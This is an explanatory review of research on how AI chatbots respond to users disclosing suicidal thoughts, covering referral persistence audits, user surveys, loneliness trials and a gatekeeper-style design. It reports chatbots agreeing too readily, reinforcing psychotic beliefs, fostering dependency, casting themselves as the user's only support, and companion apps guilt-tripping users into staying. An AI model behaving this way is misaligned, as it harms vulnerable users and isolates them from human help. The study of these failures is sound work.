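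Saltz and Leibowicz report that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the problem. Outside tests also suggest a decline, though none has measured it well. In May 2026, Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* described 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians for Mpathic, a company that also works for leading AI labs. The six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

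In DistressBench, models scored 74% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns. Almost all of those conversations had just three user messages, so the benchmark barely tests long conversations, and the lower score may reflect harder tasks rather than conversation length. Rein and colleagues tried to identify the turn at which replies got worse, but they dropped the analysis because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more than expected by chance.

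The scoring rule may also exaggerate the drop. The judges scored only the last reply, and in 21% of the multi-turn cases that Rein and colleagues examined for missing resources, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Some users would need the reminder, but others might find a third mention of the same phone number irritating, and a human helper might reasonably leave it out.

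Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one model fail. They recorded at least one violation in 18. The most common violation, found in 15 conversations, was going along with the user too readily. Emotional dependency appeared in 10, and the model reinforced psychotic beliefs in 10. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into such failures, but they show that a model can pass ordinary tests with short prompts and still fail under sustained pressure.

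The risk of drift is one of the better arguments for a short referral, because ending the conversation keeps it from getting worse. But the user can open a new chat a minute later, and the assistant may not have access to what they said in the last one. A developer could instead keep the conversation going and have a classifier recheck all of it every few turns for trends as well as alarming words. Finding out how well this works would require testing it over much longer periods than researchers have tried so far. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides, and K-Bench's stopped after 20 turns, but some people talk to the same chatbot every night for months.

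## What happens when the user declines human help

Most of these tests check whether a chatbot offers a way to reach a person, but few check what it does when the user declines. Users are likely to decline, since most people who see a crisis line's number don't call it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) also describes what psychologists call help negation, a pattern in which the worse someone's symptoms are, the less inclined they usually are to look for help.

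A user's refusal is hard to handle because the assistant has already made the referral that nearly everyone agrees it should make. If it repeats the referral, the user may decide it can't offer anything else and close the chat. If it drops the subject, it treats an answer given at a terrible moment as final. If it keeps helping, it may give the user another reason not to contact anyone. Companies have little to guide them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how people experience chatbots that decline to discuss something, and found that current designs offer little guidance on what should happen when the user pushes back.

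### Ten refusals and a change of subject

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a disclosure that clinicians had adapted from a standard scale of suicide risk. A third of the disclosures expressed a passive wish to be dead, a third active thoughts of suicide, and a third some intent to act.

Whenever the chatbot recommended human help, the simulated user declined with the next of ten prepared lines, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." This continued until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history, whatever the chatbot said, so that the researchers could see whether the chatbot returned to the referral.

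The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and soon afterwards in the other eight. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

The chatbots differed much more after the first refusal. The researchers measured persistence as the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which a chatbot still recommended human help. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending it after a single refusal at least half the time, while 27% of all conversations still included a referral after the tenth. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The table lists the chatbots from most to least persistent.

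| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 82% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 97% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 55% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13% | 66% | 95% |
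| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 5% | 50% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 1% | 8% | 88% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 8% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 37% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 35% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% |

A chatbot could stop recommending human help and still check whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the recommendation almost every time the user refused, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and recommended human help again in 76% of conversations once the subject had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also dropped the recommendation early and almost never repeated it. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help to the end but rarely asked whether the user was safe. The two GPT-5.6 models came closest to both recommending help throughout and asking about safety,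 and they also advised the user to make their surroundings safer in about 95% or more of replies.

The severity of the disclosure affected persistence less than the choice of chatbot did. Average persistence was 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead, 3.30 after active suicidal thoughts and 4.27 after a statement of intent. Severity had a clearer effect after the change of subject, with new referrals in 40% of conversations involving passive ideation and 68% of those involving intent.

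Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their immediate predecessors, and the newer version persisted less in all five pairs. Persistence fell by about half in both of OpenAI's pairs. The declines were small for the Claude models, which started near zero, and for Gemini Flash, which stayed near the maximum. The researchers could not tell why persistence fell. Developers may have trained the newer models to respect a refusal, or the change may be a side effect of training them to be more agreeable.

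### Taking the place of the help refused

In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered a disclosure with crisis numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, Claude replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same reply but did not mention outside help again.

The sooner a chatbot stopped referring the user to human help, the more likely it was to present itself as the user's source of support. This meant casting itself as the support the user had, or contrasting talking to it with how hard it is to talk to people. Offering to keep talking was not enough to count. Nepal and colleagues ranked the 17 chatbots on this behaviour and on persistence in referring, and the two rankings had a correlation of -0.80, where -1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 would mean no relationship.

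Part of this correlation could have come from how the conversations were set up. A chatbot that gave up at once contributed only the reply in which it gave up, while a persistent chatbot contributed up to ten replies. When the researchers compared only the replies to the first refusal, the correlation was still -0.74.

A better reason to treat the figure with care is that it describes 17 chatbots, not 2,550 conversations, and models from the same company tend to behave alike. All four Claude models, for example, were at one end of the ranking. The figure also depends on a language model's judgement of whether a chatbot presents itself as the user's support. In a sample of 200 replies, that model labelled 35% as doing so, while three other language models labelled between 15% and 28%. One of those three also ranked the chatbots quite differently.

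The correlation also does not show that real users in the simulated user's position would come to depend on the chatbot. But the pattern makes sense, because a chatbot that has stopped pointing the user to other people still has to offer something, and its own support is the easiest thing to offer. Gatekeepers, by contrast, learn to connect the person to help rather than provide it themselves.

### Whether the assistant should keep asking

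High persistence is not good in itself, partly because the measure scores a passing remark that a crisis line is always there the same as an urgent instruction to call it. A chatbot that stopped recommending the call and asked what made calling so hard could score zero, although many clinicians would prefer that question to a tenth recommendation to call.

There is still a good case for suggesting human help more than once, because people in a suicidal crisis are often ambivalent. A clinician whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a person may be considering suicide and considering getting help at the same time, so a refusal may express only part of what they feel. One man in Tang and colleagues' study was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis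 centre.

Someone less lucky may hear the same advice as a brush-off. One respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey grew increasingly frustrated because the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study thought giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up" on the person.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that giving up after one refusal is hard to justify, but that repeating the suggestion is not enough. They found that questions about the refusal were mostly missing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what was getting in the way.

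People's reasons for avoiding human help vary widely. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of 202 people, 62% turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person. About 28% thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody could look after him if the participant went into hospital.

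Repeating the crisis number would not address that worry. The assistant might bring it out with a single question, and could then explain what a call usually involves or help the person think of someone who could stay with him. A person who thinks their problem is too small for a professional needs a different answer, and so does a person who feels like a burden.

The audit cannot show how well this would work, because its simulated user never explained anything. Real people soften their refusals, give reasons and change their minds. Several scripted lines also stressed that the user wanted to talk only to the chatbot, which may have prompted the replies that worried the researchers. They tested the models in English, through the API and without the instructions and safeguards that apps may add. The next step would be an experiment that randomly varies the reply to a refusal and tracks what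 people do afterwards.

### How people ranked six replies

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are thinking of killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. The researchers classed three replies as favouring resources or a handoff and three as favouring engagement.

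| Resources or handoff | Engagement |
|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources immediately, before continuing | Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources or next steps |
| Acknowledge the user, then show standard crisis resources | Ask what kind of help the user wants, and stay in the conversation while offering options |
| Connect the user to a human immediately | Keep talking, and hold back resources unless the user requests them or is clearly in immediate danger |

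Overall, participants ranked acknowledging the user and then showing standard resources first, ahead of showing the resources immediately. They seem not to have objected to the crisis number, but to have wanted the chatbot to respond to the person before giving it. Opinion was split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The survey did not specify who the human would be or what they could do without the user's consent, so some participants may have pictured a kind counsellor and others the police.

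The researchers also scored each participant's preference for resources and handoff. They subtracted the average rank the participant gave the three resource or handoff replies from the average rank of the three engagement replies. Since a rank of 1 is best, a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a handoff. Ranking those three replies in the top three places gives a score of 5 − 2, or +3, and ranking them in the bottom three gives −3.

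| Group | Average score | Average rank of resource or handoff replies | Average rank of engagement replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |

The last two columns follow from the scores, because the two average ranks must add up to seven.

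People at higher risk therefore had a weaker preference for resources and handoff, but on average they did not prefer the alternative. A score near zero could mean that most of them had no strong view, or that some strongly wanted a handoff and others dreaded it. Because the most popular reply counts towards resources and handoff, the score is weak evidence of how people felt about being connected to a human in particular.

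All the participants had used AI for emotional support in the past year, so the sample leaves out people who tried it once long ago or would never consider it. Most were already receiving care, with 71% in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. They were judging a reply to an imaginary person, probably on an ordinary day, and may want something else in a crisis of their own. The researchers say these preferences do not predict which reply would be safe or effective.

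The same survey gives another reason to doubt that a standard referral has much effect once the user has heard it. Participants whose chatbots more often suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. However, those whose chatbots more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned one.

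### Fifty-three people who turned to AI in a crisis

In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 US adults through the nonprofit Mental Health America and asked each to describe their most memorable experience of turning to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 experts, including six clinicians and ten advocates for groups such as young people and rural communities.

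Among respondents, 32% said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, 33% feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to be a burden. Some of those without access had a regular therapist but could not reach them at that hour. For others, including one who had nobody but her boyfriend, the person they would normally have called was the cause of the crisis.

"Crisis" covered a wide range of situations. Relationship conflict or loss set off 40% of the crises, a worsening mental health condition 28%, and a general feeling of being overwhelmed 25%. Only four of the 53 people (8%) described turning to the chatbot during active suicidal ideation. The survey is good evidence of why people in distress choose AI, but four people are too few to show much about how AI serves people considering suicide.

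Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers call an evidence-based positive action.

| What respondents did after the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Called a helpline | 0% |

The zero is striking because some chatbots had repeatedly recommended a helpline. But more than half the respondents had never tried a helpline before, and people who like helplines may have had less reason to turn to a chatbot. With so few respondents, the result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

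Nobody knows how many of the 60% would have done the same without the chatbot. One person called the AI a "life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to ring their regular therapist in the morning, but they might have rung anyway. The sample may also overrepresent good experiences. Respondents volunteered through a mental health organisation, and 79% were satisfied with their conversation. People whom a chatbot had made worse might not have wanted to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which is a possible conflict of interest.

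The experts were warier. They accepted that people need somewhere to open up without fear of judgement, but worried about chatbots giving therapeutic advice or endlessly reassuring people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One, who runs a support group, thought human connection was more worthwhile because it was harder than turning to ChatGPT.

Ajmani and colleagues combine these views and propose that the assistant should make the user more ready to take a positive step while reducing the danger of a harmful one. On this view, a user who declines to call anyone may not be ready yet, and the assistant can talk with them about what would make a call easier.

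### How much users' preferences should count

The people most at risk seem to be the least keen on human care, which is what clinicians would most want for them. Clinicians in Tang and colleagues' study mostly favoured referring the user to human care, even though it might feel like abandonment, because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable for a crisis. One cited the principle of doing no harm.

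The practical argument for listening to users is that help does nothing for a person who leaves. People who have been through hospital admissions and crisis calls also know things about those services that a developer may not, and their lukewarm view of being referred to them may come from experience. Many people also believe that adults have a right to decide whom they talk to, whatever the consequences.

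But users can like a service without being safer because of it. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, young people find text-based support from human crisis workers helpful, but there is not enough evidence that it reduces their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A company that simply gave users what they rated highly could also miss the extra harm that people with recent suicidal thoughts reported in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey.

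Preferences also change. Tang and colleagues asked 53 users and clinicians to rate examples of chatbots declining to engage. The average rating was 3.49 out of 7 for the effect over the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. The difference is small and participants were mostly rating other people's examples, but it fits the case of the man who was angry at first and grateful later. Another user came to understand why the chatbot had declined but still felt that nobody could help.

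Surveys of AI users may also exaggerate how much people in distress want to talk to a chatbot. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they were suicidal. They were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. Their willingness to use a chatbot was largely unrelated to their willingness to seek help from people, so an assistant should not assume that someone who has opened a chat has ruled out everyone else.

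Users' preferences should guide how an assistant offers human help more than whether it keeps offering it. Responding to the person before giving the number has little downside, and neither does letting them choose between a call and a text, as one of Tang and colleagues' clinicians suggested. A wish never to hear about human help again deserves less weight, because the user can still decline if the assistant mentions it. Contacting someone without the user's consent removes that choice and needs a much stronger justification.

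How much weight the assistant gives a refusal should also depend on the danger. If a user wishes to be dead but has no plan or intent, the assistant can accept that they don't want to call anyone now, ask what makes it hard, and return to the subject later in the conversation. If a user has begun an attempt, they may die before the assistant can raise it again, so it should keep recommending emergency help even if the user is tired of hearing it.

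## Dependence on the chatbot and withdrawal from people

A user who turns down human help and keeps talking to the chatbot may get through the night more easily but could be worse off over the following months. Because a chatbot answers at any hour and does not judge, the person may confide in it and then say less to friends, family or a therapist. Those people may not know that anything is wrong, and as the relationships weaken, the person loses some of the ties that make a suicide attempt less likely. Eventually the person may come to depend on the chatbot in a way that crowds out human support or is hard to give up.

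Many people confide in chatbots. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Connection to other people is a recognised protective factor. It is much less clear that confiding in software leads people to confide less in each other or lose relationships as a result.

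### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had struggled with anxiety, poor sleep and physical symptoms since the previous autumn, and had moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and see doctors. Five months after her death, her best friend checked her ChatGPT history and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had mostly used it for tasks like finding recipes and writing job applications. But she had also given it instructions, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry.

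Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the exchanges in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). In early November, Sophie told ChatGPT that she was planning to kill herself but didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone right away. When she mentioned her suicidal thoughts another time, it listed steps that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Sophie wrote that she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to.

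Sophie told her parents in December that she was suicidal, so NPR's headline is not quite right. She described it as a passing crisis and said they didn't have to worry. Her parents, her therapist and her best friend did not know how much danger she was in.

ChatGPT therefore did refer her to human help, though nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, read the log for NPR. She thought that ChatGPT had not recognised Sophie's shame, and that Sophie's reluctance to confide in her therapist called for a conversation about why. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues audited also rarely asked users why.

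*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter Sophie's death. But she thinks that without it, more of Sophie's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and Sophie might be alive. In an interview with Hepburn, *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, Reiley calls the chatbot a "release valve" that let Sophie keep her secret.

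She may be right, but we can't tell from the log whom Sophie would have confided in if she had never used a chatbot. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, some because they feared being sent to hospital, and Reiley wonders whether Sophie feared this too. Without ChatGPT, Sophie might have told her best friend everything, or she might have told nobody and had nothing urging her to get help. Cases like hers also become known because someone has died, while a woman who finds the words with a chatbot's help and then tells her sister is unlikely to make the news.

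### Loneliness among heavy users

Surveys consistently link heavy chatbot use with loneliness or a more limited social life. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion apps, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. It could not establish whether these users had withdrawn from people or had turned to chatbots because they already had few people in their lives.

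Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence of whether chatbots reduce time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being all in the second survey, so the same pattern could appear if people turned to chatbots after their friends moved away. The study also lost nearly two-thirds of its original participants.

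In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

Participants in this randomised trial chose for themselves how long to use ChatGPT, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation, like those from the surveys. Someone going through a separation, for example, might both chat more and become lonelier.

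### What changes when researchers control the use

Fang and colleagues randomised whether participants typed or used one of two voices, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who already socialised little, personal conversations were also associated with less socialising afterwards. This could matter for isolated users in a crisis, but the study made many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it made people more or less lonely.

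*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

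Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user or keep its distance. Their 2,028 participants each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions made people about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, but did not measurably improve or harm their emotional or social health.

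Over the month, about 23% of participants grew sadder when conversations ended while liking the chatbot less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model rather than a distant one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These results show that a chatbot's design can make people want more of it without making them better off, though feeling sad when a chat ends is very different from giving up one's friends.

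The strongest evidence that AI displaces human contact is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, but their mood and general well-being had not changed.

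In this trial, the researchers did control whether people used AI, so the result is more than a correlation, but there are still reasons for caution. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The study also left out anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, possibly including the most dependent users.

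Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI. Such contact may matter because a colleague who drops by with a question might also notice that someone looks unwell. But the trial does not show that a person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts becomes less likely to tell a friend.

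Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to testing that. They asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with. Each person then talked it over with an AI that either took their side or stayed neutral. Those who got the agreeable AI were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected to work harder to make their confidant understand. Both effects were small, and the researchers did not check whether people went on to talk to their confidant.

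In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, the same team found that users of the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but did not spend less time with other people. An agreeable chatbot may therefore make human company less satisfying before it reduces the time people spend with others, if it ever does. The researchers chose topics on which agreement was likely to be unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

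Together, these trials make it plausible that chatbots displace some human contact, but the effects are small and none of the trials focused on suicidal people. A small average effect could hide a large one in the few people who confide in a chatbot every night.

### Features that keep people talking

Chatbots that agree too readily may encourage withdrawal because they seldom question a user's reasons for it. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues describe how this might happen in depression. A user who feels hopeless and blames themselves wants to avoid people, and the chatbot treats this wish as understandable. The user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot accepts that too. A friend might accept the withdrawal at first but later visit to check on the user.

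SIM-VAIL tests chatbots for harmful replies. Its team, one of whom works for Microsoft AI, ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Replies tended to become more worrying as conversations went on, and some of the most worrying went to simulated users who sought emotional closeness with the chatbot. Newer models did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Because the test is designed to draw out bad replies, it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

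Companies have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots agreeable. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 55% wanted to continue with the one that took their side. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

Many chatbots also end their replies with a question or an offer to do something else. Reiley told Hepburn that she sees these endings as a way to hold people's attention. In a crisis, though, a closing question can be one a clinician would recommend, such as whether the user is safe or who else knows how they feel. Such a question can lead the user towards other people, while an offer to write another list of calming exercises keeps them in the chat. Nobody appears to have tested whether either kind of ending changes how often suicidal users contact someone.

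Memory could deepen attachment by making a chatbot seem more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. People noticed the difference and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but memory had little effect on most other outcomes, including emotional and social health. Four weeks of short chats may be too little for memory to matter. Memory could also be useful to a suicidal user, since an assistant that remembers a sister's name can ask whether the user has spoken to her.

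Some companion apps go further and try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a language model chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in total. The apps replied with an emotional appeal 37% of the time, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

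These tactics could be dangerous for a person who has just decided to stop chatting and ring their brother. But De Freitas and colleagues chose to study companion apps, which sell an ongoing relationship, rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT. Their findings are a good argument against guilt-tripping messages, which have no place in a crisis conversation, but a weaker argument against letting a general assistant talk about suicide at all.

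### Users with nobody else to tell

Sophie Rottenberg had loving parents, a close friend and a therapist. A chatbot could take the place of people like these, but some users have no such support. Someone who has just moved to a new country, or whose only relationship is with an abusive partner, may have nobody but the chatbot to talk to tonight. These users may benefit most from a chatbot but also be most at risk from it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that companion apps can help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly among people who already lack support.

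Human company still seems better where it is available. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. The same review also covers research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. An isolated user could reasonably accept the chatbot's company for now, as long as it does not stop them looking for human company.

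Confiding in a chatbot could also be practice for confiding in a person. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that people can use AI companions to rehearse difficult conversations. Someone who has never said "I've been thinking about suicide" may find it easier to type it first to a chatbot, which can't be shocked. The chatbot can then help them decide whom to tell, how much to say and what to do if that person responds clumsily. Some of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed did talk to a friend or relative after using a chatbot, but they might have done so anyway.

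A referral-only reply can also leave the user isolated. It avoids building a bond, but a user who won't call the number it gives is then alone with the problem, and may move to a companion app with fewer safeguards. An assistant that keeps talking risks presenting itself as the user's support, as some did in Nepal and colleagues' audit. The conversation can only work as practice for telling someone if it keeps coming back to the people the user might tell.

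### Telling substitution from practice

Someone could feel less lonely because a chatbot helped them open up to a friend, or because they no longer felt the need for friends. A fall in loneliness therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot replaces people or prepares users to talk to them. Time spent chatting doesn't show this either, since a long conversation might end with the user calling their mother.

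A more useful measure is whether the user tells another person about their suicidal thoughts. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to a short referral, a chatbot that mainly listens, or one that also helps them prepare to tell someone. Everyone would get crisis contacts and emergency advice. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| What researchers would measure | If the chatbot replaces people | If the chatbot is practice |
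|---|---|---|
| Whether users tell someone about their suicidal thoughts | Fewer do so than after a short referral, or they do so later | More do so, or they do so sooner |
| How much they reveal | They play down the danger | They are more open about it |
| Where they turn in the next crisis | Increasingly to the chatbot alone | Increasingly to a person, with or without the chatbot |
| What happens if they lose access to the chatbot | They start confiding more in people | They keep confiding in the people they have already told |

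The researchers should ask how much people reveal, because Sophie did tell her parents, and her case would have counted as a success if the only question were whether she had told anyone. With the user's permission, the researchers could also ask the person the user told what that person had understood.

Both hypotheses could be true of different users, in which case the average might show no effect. The researchers would therefore need to report results separately for people who had someone to confide in at the start and people who did not. For those who had no one, the relevant outcome is whether they eventually find someone, which may take much longer than four weeks, the length of the longest of these trials.

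## Keeping the conversation going while bringing in a person

### The chatbot as a community helper

To prepare a user to tell someone, a chatbot has to keep talking while steering the conversation towards other people. Kaveladze and colleagues model this on community helpers, also called gatekeepers. They quote Snyder, who wrote in 1971 that this approach is "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure". It trains the people whom a community's troubled members already go to. More than a million people a week may already be telling ChatGPT about suicide, so by this reasoning it has the role whether or not OpenAI wanted it to.

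In their model, the chatbot asks directly how much danger the user is in and responds in proportion. It stays supportive before and during any referral. The user and the chatbot choose the next step together, from options that are realistic for the user and familiar in their culture, such as a local peer-support group, a telehealth appointment or help with housing. If the user is willing, they can also write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. Throughout, the chatbot is open about its limits and privacy practices, and tells the user that trained people are more reliable.

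Rehearsing the call is sensible because many people reach a helpline's website but go no further. About 3,800 people a month complete a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's site, according to Van der Burgt's *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. Around 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Someone who has practised an opening sentence and knows roughly what the counsellor will ask may find the call less frightening.

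The model is harder to apply to software than to teachers or clergy, because a teacher, for example, will see the student again tomorrow and can tell a colleague. Kaveladze and colleagues also describe a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien friend. The user may find it jarring if the chatbot suddenly becomes a sober helper, but the alien persona is no better suited to a crisis. The researchers limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents.

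They also want the chatbot to stay engaged without encouraging over-reliance, and these aims can conflict. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots more often urged them to keep talking, acted like a therapist or promised confidentiality tended to rely on them more. The correlations were modest, and people who already relied on a chatbot may have prompted this behaviour.

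Kaveladze and colleagues have ties to Microsoft and the training company LivingWorks. Their 14-person team also includes all ten researchers who wrote the study by Ajmani and colleagues, which also concludes that a chatbot should be a bridge to other people, so the two papers do not support each other independently. The success of human gatekeepers does not settle the question either, since training them has not clearly reduced suicide.

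Some clinicians hold a similar view. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, told the psychiatrist Allen Frances in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025) that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like bridges, pushing harder for human contact as the user's distress rises and reminding the user every time that they are machines. In an acute crisis, the chatbot would offer to connect the user to 988 and suggest ways to lower their stress while they are on the line. Whiteside also wants AI companies to help pay for the crisis services that would receive these users. Her approach leaves less room than Kaveladze and colleagues' for a user who would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

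### From "nobody would miss me" to a message

Suppose again that a user who came for help with a job application writes, "I don't think anyone would miss me." The assistant asks whether they are having thoughts of ending their life. The user says they sometimes do, but they have no plan and do not intend to act tonight. If they had a plan or intended to act tonight, the assistant would turn to emergency help.

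Here the AI might say, "Thank you for telling me. You can call or text 988 at any hour, and please do that first if tonight gets worse. I'm an AI, so I can't come over or check on you tomorrow. Who has been easiest to be around lately?" The user mentions a cousin, Dan, but adds that Dan has a new baby and doesn't need this as well.

The assistant has never met Dan and can't promise that he will be glad to hear from the user, but it can make the request smaller: "You know him and I don't. Do you feel safe talking to him? If so, we could write something that lets him pick the time." It suggests this message: "Hi Dan, I've been having a hard time and I'd like to talk. Do you have ten minutes tonight or tomorrow?"

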